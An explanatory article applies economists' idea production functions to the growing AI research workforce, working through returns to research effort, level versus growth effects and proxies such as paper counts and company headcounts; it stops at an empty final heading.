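# Research Workforce Growth and the Pace of AI Capability Gains

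## What would it mean for more researchers to speed up AI?

The AI research workforce, made up of the people who devise the methods behind AI systems and the engineers who build and test them, has grown fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. AI systems improved fast over the same years, and some of that improvement must come from the extra people. But the companies were also buying chips rapidly, and a field can need more people every year just to maintain its pace, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. Economists developed a way to reason about this for whole economies in the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to AI.

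### Two routes to a better model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers inside them. During training, a computer runs an enormous quantity of text or other data through the program and slightly adjusts the numbers after each step to improve the program's predictions. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes.

One way to get a better model is to train it with more compute and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

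The other way to speed up AI is better software, which in this literature covers nearly everything except the chips: the structure of the network, the training procedure, the choice and cleaning of data, and the tools built around the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues measure software efficiency, written A, by how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method matches last year's result with a third of the compute, A has tripled. As a simple illustration, they note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

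A developer can use such an efficiency gain to train an equally good model for less money, or keep the same budget and train a stronger one. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute, which Anson Ho, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. If a company quadruples its training compute while A triples, it can train a model as good as one built with twelve times the compute and the old methods. Scores on broad capability scales have risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so a given percentage increase in effective compute improves capabilities by about the same amount whether it comes from greater efficiency or more training compute.

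The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that recent improvements saved more at large scale. The multiplication also doesn't fit distillation well, the practice of training a small model on the output of a bigger one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to train the small model, but as Epoch AI notes in its newsletter, it doesn't help the owner of the biggest model build a more capable one with the same compute. Some researchers also define A more broadly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes savings in the compute needed to run a finished model and any gain in what the model can do.

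### Ideas have to be tried out

Software improves because people have ideas, but most ideas about neural networks fail, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. Researchers find out by training models, which also uses chips. The compute used for these experiments, written K, is easy to confuse with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that people discussing compute in AI progress usually mean training compute and only sometimes experiment compute, although a shortage of experiment compute could hold back research no matter how many people a company hires.

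Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product.

Small experiments don't always show whether an idea will work at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers would probably have been wasted effort on a model as weak as GPT-2, but it became very important for later models. So researchers may have to wait until they have the chips to test an idea at large scale before they can tell whether it works.

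### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an equation that they call an idea production function. The version that matters here goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, now at Stanford. Jones was explaining the growth of whole economies, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, list later uses in computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and fit it themselves to chess programs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI companies in this form:

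dA/dt = θ A^φ E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises. On the right, E is research effort, which combines researchers' labour and experiment compute, and the constant θ only sets the scale. It is simplest to start by leaving out compute, so that E = L, the number of researchers.

The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the staff would double the speed of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because two teams may chase the same idea without knowing it. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the economists' name for λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter, which is also called the parallelisation penalty.

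The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ = 0, a fixed staff adds the same amount to A every year. Adding 1 when A is 10 is a 10% improvement, but adding 1 when A is 100 is only a 1% improvement. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help, so the yearly addition grows as A grows. With φ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles what the same staff can add in a year, but halves the percentage improvement. A fixed staff produces the same percentage improvement every year only if φ = 1. If φ is negative, even the absolute additions shrink as A grows.

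There are thus two thresholds, and the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" may refer to either. For this reason, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, alternates between writing the equation with φ and with β = 1 − φ, which measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder. Percentage improvements are what matter for AI because effective compute is a product, so the relevant threshold is φ = 1. Above it, a fixed number of researchers would improve software at an ever-increasing percentage rate. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues report that measured values of φ in industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below 1.

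### Steady hiring gives steady progress

What happens, then, if φ is below 1 and the workforce keeps growing? Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns the left side into the growth rate of software efficiency, g_A:

g_A = θ A^(φ−1) L^λ

Two forces act on the right side. Since φ − 1 is negative, the first factor shrinks as software improves, which is the equation's way of expressing that the next percent is harder than the last. The second factor grows as the workforce does. Progress holds steady when the two cancel. To find where that happens, let the workforce grow at a constant rate g, take logarithms of both sides and differentiate with respect to time. The result is

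(rate of change of log g_A) = λg − (1−φ) g_A

In a steady state g_A does not change, so the left side is zero, and

g_A = [λ/(1−φ)] × g = r·g

Economists call the fraction r = λ/(1−φ) the returns to research effort. If the workforce grows at a constant rate g, the steady state is for software to improve at a constant rate r·g. Software progress moves towards this rate wherever it starts. When software is improving faster than r·g, the right side of the line before the result is negative and progress slows. When it is improving more slowly, progress speeds up.

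In the steady state, software efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of the workforce. Forethought defines r using doublings of cumulative research instead, but the two definitions agree when research grows at a constant rate, because the cumulative total then grows at the same rate. Erdil and colleagues add that dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input gives a crude estimate of r, which works well near a steady state but can mislead away from one.

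If r is 1.5, which lies within the wide range of published estimates for AI, a workforce that grows 20% a year multiplies software efficiency by 1.2^1.5 each year, a gain of about 31%. If the workforce grows 40% a year, efficiency multiplies by 1.4^1.5 each year, a gain of about 66%.

The yearly gain stays at 31% as the workforce grows. After ten years of 20% annual growth, the field employs about six times as many people as at the start, but they produce the same percentage gain each year as the original staff did.

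### A higher level or a faster rate

"More researchers speed up AI" can therefore mean quite different things, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it because they mean different things. It is plainly true in the sense that progress would slow without the new hires. Suppose the workforce has been growing 20% a year for a long time, with λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.6 (which gives r = 1.5), and then hiring stops, but everyone keeps their job and works as hard as before. Software progress falls from 31% a year to about 19% after five years and 14% after ten, so steady progress in this setting requires a growing workforce.

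A lasting increase in the pace of progress requires more than a growing workforce. The workforce has to grow at a faster rate, say 40% a year instead of 20%, and keep doing so. That is hard to sustain, since ten years at 40% makes the workforce 29 times as large. Jones argues that in whole economies the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, so growth in living standards eventually depends on population growth. AI can avoid this limit for a good while by drawing people from other fields, but its human workforce will eventually face it too.

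Between the two cases lies the large one-off expansion. Suppose that the whole field doubles its staff overnight and afterwards goes back to growing 20% a year from the new, larger base. Progress jumps at once by a factor of 2^λ. Then the gain fades, because the faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. The pace sinks back towards 31%, but the ground gained in the meantime is not lost, and software efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. With the same values of λ and φ as before, solving the equation gives this path:

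| Years after the doubling | Pace of software progress, per year | Software efficiency, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 31% | 1.0 times |
| 0 | 51% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 41% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 36% | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 33% | 2.6 times |
| In the long run | 31% | 2.8 times |

Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. It can still be valuable. Growing at 20% a year, the workforce would have taken 3.8 years to double anyway, so the overnight doubling leaves software permanently 3.8 years ahead of its old schedule, but the lead never grows beyond that.

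Temporary and lasting effects are hard to tell apart as they happen, because a series of one-off expansions can look like a lasting trend for decades. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that rising education and research intensity had kept the United States far from its steady state. A few years of fast hiring and fast progress in AI could likewise reflect either a steady state or a temporary boost from the latest expansion, and these imply different outcomes when hiring slows.

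### Putting experiment compute back in

So far, effort has included only people. The simplest way to bring experiment compute back in is the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^γ L^(1−γ), where E is effort, K is compute, L is staff and γ is a constant. A 1% rise in compute then always raises effort by γ percent, and a 1% rise in staff raises it by 1 − γ percent, however much of either there already is. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) starts from this function, with computers as the capital and the number of people in AI-related occupations as the labour.

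The steady-state result still holds, with one change. Software now grows at r times the growth rate of effort, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input's weight equals its share of research spending.

Including compute greatly changes how much progress can be attributed to workforce growth. Suppose staff and experiment compute each have a weight of one half, and staff grow 20% a year as before. If experiment compute doesn't grow, effort rises by less than 10% a year and software improves by 15%, about half the figure from the labour-only version. If experiment compute triples every year, the same hiring goes with software that improves 2.6-fold a year. In the second case, plotting headcount against progress would make researchers look far more productive than they were,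 because most of the progress came from the added compute. Cobb-Douglas is only one possibility, a middle case in which extra staff can always make up for missing compute, but at a worsening rate. If research needs staff and compute in something closer to fixed proportions, extra staff without extra compute would soon achieve very little.

### Faster researchers, faster software, faster AI

The same equations apply when a company gives its existing researchers better tools instead of hiring more. AI systems now write code and run experiments for their developers, and people discussing the effect often confuse three separate numbers.

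Researcher uplift is the factor by which the tools raise what a researcher gets done. With an uplift of 4, each person gets as much done as if they worked four times as fast, which has the same effect in the equation as quadrupling L. The software speed-up is the factor by which software efficiency grows faster as a result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that a speed-up of ten would fit a year of progress at the old pace into about five weeks. The overall speed-up is the factor by which capabilities rise faster, counting both software and training compute.

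The speedup normally shrinks at each step from researchers' labour to AI capabilities. Suppose AI tools quadruple the labour input, labour has a weight of one half in research effort, and the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.6. If experiment compute stays the same, research effort only doubles, since 4^0.5 = 2. Because of the parallelisation penalty, doubled effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast. If training compute was quadrupling each year while software efficiency tripled, software accounted for somewhat under half of the growth in effective compute, so capabilities rise only about 1.2 times as fast as before. An engineer at such a company could truthfully report that the tools had quadrupled their output, while someone watching capability scores from outside might not notice a change. Cunningham and colleagues make the first part of this point, warning that gains on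 human tasks overstate gains in research output because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

An uplift that stays at 4 also acts like a one-off expansion of the workforce. Jones makes a parallel argument about schooling. If every researcher gets twenty years of education, they all become more productive by a constant amount, which raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. In the example, with r = 1.5 and software already tripling each year, the software speed-up would shrink from 1.5 to less than 1.2 within two years. The tools would have to keep improving to sustain the speed-up. They may well do so, since better AI makes better tools, and that feedback separates AI research from the fields for which economists first wrote these equations.

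## What happened in other fields when researcher numbers grew?

In the early 1990s, leading economic models predicted that more researchers would mean faster growth. The prediction rested on the fact that a thousand factories can use the same invention at once without using it up. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, traces the close link between these models and the size of the economy to this property of ideas. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers, which amounts to setting φ = 1 in the idea production function. Doubling the research workforce would therefore double the growth rate, and a permanent research subsidy would raise it permanently.

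Charles Jones's 1995 paper showed that economic growth had not sped up as the number of researchers rose. The share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of a percent (Jones 2002), yet income per person kept growing at roughly the same pace as it had since 1870. Jones concluded that φ must be below 1, meaning that the growing workforce only offset the rising difficulty of each further percent of growth.

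Other economists defended the older view by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers may be spreading out over more projects. If the number working on each product stayed the same, research on that product could be as productive as ever. National totals would not show this, so economists needed data on individual products to settle the question.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

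Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected such data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate of what the research improves, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled workers the budget could have hired. Spending on equipment therefore counts as labour, and a less talented recruit on lower pay counts as less than one researcher. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

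Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research effort at some 40 chip companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate of transistor counts would also have risen 18-fold, but it hardly changed. The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

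Farming shows the same pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while research on better corn and soybean seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Cotton is a partial exception. If we include research on pesticides and herbicides, cotton research grew only 1.7-fold and its productivity rose slightly.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that drug companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. For cancer, they compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. The ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But research productivity in cancer had risen from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder.

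Finally, they looked at publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, staff, market value or sales per worker as a rough sign of successful research. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample, by about 9% a year on average. This is their least precise data, since a company's sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas.

The table shows some of their results. The fourth column gives β, which equals 1 − φ, and the last column gives the returns to research effort, r. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1, so r = 1/β.

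| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Research productivity, change per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −7% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −10% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6% | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Listed companies (sales), three decades | 4-fold | −11% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

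Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips had much higher returns to research. When a technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever the value of β, and effort on chips rose quickly because demand for better computers was strong enough to justify the expense. Each doubling of transistor counts took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. For the economy as a whole, β = 3.4 implies that research effort must rise more than tenfold for each doubling of productivity.

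### Why each improvement takes more people

Several explanations would fit nearly all of these results, because β shows only that percentage gains got harder, not why. The simplest is that researchers find the easy ideas first.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) proposed in 2009 that the growth of knowledge burdens new researchers, who have to learn more of what others found before they can add to it. They can specialise more narrowly, but then each project needs more specialists. Bloom and colleagues summarise evidence that inventors had become older when they filed their first patent and that research teams had become larger.

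Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, mention two further possibilities from recent work. As research expands, it may draw in people less suited to it, which temporarily lowers average productivity. Researchers may also lack the equipment they need to be productive because investment in it has not kept up. In a field that is hiring fast, more equipment would solve the problem if equipment is what researchers lack, but would do little if easy ideas are running out.

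Researchers in large fields may also overlook good ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that researchers faced with too many papers rely on the well-known ones, and that new ideas arriving too quickly crowd each other out before any can gain a following.

Their data fit this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The ranking of the top 50 papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects they examined.

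It is less clear that field size is the cause. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have a settled canon because researchers have worked out which ideas are good. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they can't rule this out, though field size still has an effect in their analysis after they account for time. Another limitation is that citations measure attention, and researchers can keep citing the same famous papers while their field's methods improve rapidly.

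Chu and Evans also found fewer "disruptive" papers in large fields. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faults in the data. The measure is vulnerable to such faults. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, the paper looks completely disruptive because no later paper can appear to cite both it and its sources. If such gaps are more common in old records, disruptiveness would appear to fall even if science had not changed. The findings on citation shares and rankings don't use this measure, so they are more reliable.

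### Does the result depend on how it is measured?

Bloom and colleagues count a steady percentage improvement as a steady flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, questions this benchmark. If corn yields rise by the same number of bushels every year, farmers might reasonably say that research is doing as well as ever, even though the percentage gain is shrinking. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But research productivity also fell in medicine, where they counted new drugs and years of life instead of percentages. Percentages are also the natural unit for AI, because capabilities track percentage gains in effective compute.

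The size of r depends on the unit. If transistors shrink equally in length and width, halving their width quadruples the number that fit on a chip, so the same history gives r = 5 for transistor counts and only 2.5 for transistor width. Keeping up the pace took 18 times the effort in either case, but comparisons of r between chips and corn use quite different units.

Research effort is also hard to measure. According to the blog Nintil, the result for chips changes dramatically with the choice of companies. Counting Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold, which could mean that Intel became worse at research rather than that ideas became harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues didn't use that figure as their main estimate. Their industry-wide estimates range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold fall, so productivity clearly fell, but the size of the decline is quite uncertain.

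The most serious challenge comes from Fort and colleagues, who ask separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth, two questions that Bloom and colleagues combine. Fort and colleagues matched patents to confidential census records covering nearly all private American employers from 1977 onwards. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker stayed at least as strong. But the part of companies' growth not explained by their patents, size or age declined after the early 2000s, possibly because companies now learn less from each other's ideas.

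The two teams disagree mainly because one counts patents and the other measures growth. They also adjust spending differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues correct for consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than skilled wages. Research effort therefore appears to grow faster, which should make research productivity look worse.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because many inventions are never patented and companies may change what they choose to patent, although Fort and colleagues obtained similar results with measures of patent quality. The rise in patents per researcher that they found can also be consistent with a φ below 1. If each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge, a φ of 0.5 would produce exactly this rise. The finding is harder to reconcile with the strongly negative φ that Bloom and colleagues infer for the whole economy. Fort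 and colleagues also report that the total stock of patents has grown at an increasing percentage rate, with large swings, which is difficult to explain if ideas are steadily getting harder to find.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that the main obstacle to economic growth may lie outside research, and that ideas may have become harder to sell. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of the article's co-authors works, applies this argument to AI. If low research productivity is the main constraint on growth, a large number of AI researchers is what the economy needs, but if the constraint is elsewhere, adding researchers may help less than hoped.

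### How much of this applies to AI?

Whether ideas still produce economic growth matters less for AI capabilities. An AI company can put a better training method straight into its next model, and the gain in software efficiency counts as progress even if no one's sales grow. The closest precedent is probably chips, another general-purpose technology with strong demand and rapid percentage gains. But chips kept improving at that pace only because research effort kept growing.

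However, r varies too much across these fields to give a usable forecast for AI. If the AI research workforce grows 20% a year and r is 5, as it is for transistor counts, software efficiency eventually grows 2.5-fold a year. With the economy-wide r of 0.3, it eventually grows less than 6% a year. Narrowing that range requires estimates of r from AI research.

AI researchers also get results sooner than most researchers. A plant breeder may wait a season to see whether a cross has worked, and a clinical trial can take years, but many experiments on neural networks finish within hours or days. Successful methods are also easy to copy because they are largely code. A blog post on Chu and Evans's 2021 paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS), argues that although large fields may neglect new theories, tools that a small laboratory can check for itself still spread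 quickly. It gives deep learning as an example.

These advantages make AI research faster, but they don't necessarily stop it from getting harder. If experiments suddenly took a tenth of the time, θ would rise and progress would speed up. But unless experiments kept getting faster, the boost would fade, as it would after a one-off expansion of the workforce.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, which would also work poorly for AI. AI companies spend much of their research budgets on compute, which gets cheaper while skilled wages rise. Dividing those budgets by wages would miss much of the growth in experiments and make AI researchers look more productive than they are. AI is also a young field, and newcomers may still have less to learn than in physics or medicine. If AI follows the path of cancer research, where productivity rose for a decade before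 it fell, estimates from its early years will overstate what later researchers can achieve.

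## How fast has the AI research workforce grown?

Nobody keeps a census of AI researchers, so analysts count proxies such as papers, conference submissions or company staff. Growth rates for these proxies range from less than 10% a year to a tripling every year. The choice of proxy greatly affects any crude estimate of r, the returns to research effort. For example, if software efficiency triples every year and compute is left out, r is 1 if the workforce also triples, about 1.6 if it doubles, and about 13 if it grows by 9%.

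### Papers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, to count AI papers. It counts about 102,000 for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year over that period, a rate that doubles it in a little over eight years. In 2024 it grew by 6.3%.

The definition of an AI paper is broad. A program assigns each computer science paper topics from a list of 15,000, based on its title and abstract, and it classifies 41% of the papers as AI. Someone who applies an existing image classifier to crop diseases may well count the same as someone who invents a better way to train one. The count also covers only English-language papers. In 2024 the database was missing the author country for 39% of the papers, a spike that Stanford HAI thinks reflects changes in the records.

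The growth rate depends on how the AI research workforce is defined. United Nations University reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025. Many of these papers probably come from chemists and biologists who use AI in their own work, which does little to raise software efficiency.

Growth looks slower over several decades. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* finds that papers and patents both doubled about every ten years, or grew 7% a year, although patenting has sped up since 2012. Stanford HAI's figures show the same surge, with AI patents granted worldwide rising from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, an average increase of 29% a year. But China granted about three quarters of the 2024 total, so the worldwide figure depends heavily on how readily China grants patents.

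### Fitting a curve to the counts

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has standard curves for describing how a field grows. The simplest is the exponential:

N(t) = N₀ e^(gt)

If the number of papers grows exponentially, its logarithm follows a straight line, ln N = ln N₀ + gt. Here N is the number of papers t years after the first year, N₀ is the number in the first year and g is the growth rate. An analyst can estimate g by fitting a line to the logarithms of the yearly counts and taking its slope. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or roughly 0.69/g. For the OpenAlex papers, the first and last years alone give g = ln(258/102)/11 = 0.084 and a doubling time of 8.2 years.

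Exponential growth can't continue forever, since a field eventually runs short of people, money or readers. The logistic curve adds a ceiling, M:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M)

While N is a tiny fraction of M, the bracket is close to 1 and the field grows almost exponentially. As N rises, the bracket shrinks and the percentage growth rate falls, reaching half its original value when the field is at half its ceiling and zero at the ceiling.

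Two hypothetical fields each start with 1,000 papers a year and have the same g of 0.25, so both initially grow by about 28% a year. Only one has a ceiling, which is 100,000 papers a year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 5 | 3,490 | 3,410 | 2% |
| 10 | 12,200 | 11,000 | 11% |
| 15 | 42,500 | 30,000 | 42% |
| 20 | 148,000 | 60,000 | 147% |

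The two fields are hard to tell apart for the first ten years. Paper counts are noisy, and a database can shift them by several percent just by adding a few journals. An exponential curve fitted to the second field's first ten years would have a slightly lower g and match the data very well, but it would badly overestimate year 20. The early data contain almost no information about the ceiling because it has hardly affected them yet.

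The slower growth of AI papers in 2024 could be the start of such a bend, the end of a temporary boom, or a result of recent papers not yet being in the database, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

In a 2023 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mario Krenn and colleagues reported that a network of AI research concepts was growing exponentially, with a doubling time of roughly 23 months. They built the network by extracting some 64,000 concepts from about 143,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv and linking two concepts whenever the same paper mentioned both. They then tested whether a program could predict which unlinked concepts researchers would combine next.

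That doubling time is for the number of papers posted each month in four arXiv categories covering AI and machine learning, not for the number of concepts or researchers. A network of concepts can also grow without any new researchers, because existing ones add a link each time they combine two familiar ideas for the first time.

Doubling every 23 months means growing 44% a year. At that rate, the number of papers would have grown 53-fold between 2013 and 2024, but the OpenAlex count grew only 2.5-fold. The figures differ because they cover different papers. Machine learning expanded within AI as older approaches lost ground, and many researchers who had published only in journals began posting preprints too. The first change moves researchers within AI, and the second may only add copies of papers that would have existed anyway. So 23 months is a plausible doubling time for machine learning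 preprints during a boom, but a poor estimate for the AI workforce.

### Conference submissions

Machine learning researchers send much of their best work to three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Submission counts are more up to date than publication counts because organisers know the total within days of the deadline. By the organisers' counts, NeurIPS received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,600 in 2025, growth of 18% a year. ICML submissions rose from about 6,500 in 2023 to 12,100 in 2025, or 36% a year. ICLR submissions grew fastest, from about 7,300 for the 2024 meeting to 11,600 for 2025 and more than 19,000 for 2026.

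These totals count many papers more than once. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and authors often revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. The same paper can therefore appear in all three totals within a year. If reviewers become stricter or more authors resubmit rejected papers, submissions rise even if nobody writes more papers.

ICLR's total rose by more than 60% in a single year, and the number of machine learning researchers is unlikely to have grown as fast. AI tools that write code and text probably account for some of the rise, since they let the same people finish more papers.

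Conference attendance is closer to a count of people. Stanford HAI puts total attendance at major AI conferences at about 101,000 in 2025, including 26,000 at NeurIPS, 11,000 at ICLR and 8,000 at ICML. But a researcher who goes to three conferences counts three times, and online attendance is hard to measure. ICML's attendance spiked in 2021, when the conference was held online, which reflects the lower cost of attending more than growth in the workforce.

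### From papers to people

The number of papers depends on three things: how many researchers there are, how many papers each of them signs in a year, and how many authors share each paper. With L for researchers, p for papers signed per researcher and a for authors per paper,

number of papers = L × p / a

Suppose the number of papers grows by 30% in a year, each researcher co-authors 15% more papers, and the average team becomes 5% larger. The workforce has then grown by 1.30 × 1.05 / 1.15 − 1, or about 19%. Using paper growth as the estimate would overstate workforce growth by more than half. If team size grows faster than papers per researcher, paper growth understates workforce growth.

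Counting distinct authors avoids this problem but brings others. Two papers by "Wei Zhang" may come from one person or two, and errors in matching papers to people become more common as the field grows. The count also needs a rule for when someone has left the field, because a cumulative count permanently includes a student who publishes once and then takes a job in banking.

Stanford HAI reports a count of AI authors and inventors by the company Zeki, which identifies people by their visible output, such as papers, datasets and models. For 2025, Zeki counted 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, with a total of about 523,000 across the 21 countries listed. The data exclude China, the largest producer of AI papers, so the world total must be considerably higher.

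National counts also change when researchers move between countries. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. That slows the growth of the American workforce, but researchers who stay in other countries still count toward the global total.

A count tends to grow faster when it is easier to qualify for. On GitHub, the website where programmers share code, the number of AI projects rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, an average of 79% a year. Only about 207,000, or 4%, have stars from at least ten users, a rough sign that anyone else has taken an interest. Most of the rest are personal experiments, so the number of projects is a reasonable measure of how many people try out AI, but not of how many improve it.

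### Staff at the leading companies

A more basic weakness of using papers to measure the workforce is that the people who build the most capable models publish relatively little. Universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies only 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code. If a professor joins OpenAI and stops publishing, the author count falls even though the workforce at the frontier has grown.

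Company headcounts are a closer measure of the L in the idea production function. Cunningham and colleagues cite total staff doubling or tripling each year, which is far above any growth rate for papers over a similar period.

Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from PitchBook, a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers and engineers from other staff, such as lawyers, salespeople and customer support. They therefore assumed that the research share of staff had stayed constant. This assumption is doubtful for a company that began as a laboratory and later acquired millions of customers. If a company grows from 500 people to 2,000 while the research share falls from 80% to 50%, its total staff quadruples but its research staff grows only 2.5-fold.

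Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, updated its prospectus in late 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation for the third quarter. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month. Together, these figures imply about 5,300 employees across all roles.

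Revenue per employee allows a rough check on that headcount. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts it at $6.6 million over twelve months. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Fried's figure includes those months, the company had at least 5,000 employees, which is consistent with 5,300. The number of researchers and research engineers must be lower. Even 5,300 would be only 1% of the authors and inventors in Zeki's 21 countries, so the workforce at the frontier could double without noticeably changing the size of the field.

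Comparable figures for the other large developers are harder to obtain. Google, Meta and Alibaba report staff for the whole company, of which AI researchers are a small part, while DeepSeek is privately owned.

Payroll is an unreliable measure of workforce growth because pay can rise much faster than headcount. Anthropic's average pay works out to about $1.3 million per employee per year. Companies have been bidding against each other for the same people, which raises spending on research without adding researchers. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year.

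Moves between companies also distort headcounts. If OpenAI hires a hundred people from Google, OpenAI's research workforce grows but the field's doesn't. Adding up headcounts across the leading companies cancels out moves among them, but people who already worked on AI at universities or smaller companies still count as new when they join. Growth at the leading companies therefore overstates growth in the whole field, perhaps by a lot.

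Headcount also doesn't capture everything a company spends on research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's short-term compute contracts alone cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about three times its entire payroll. Some of that compute served customers, so the ratio doesn't measure labour's weight in research effort.

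### Are the newcomers as good?

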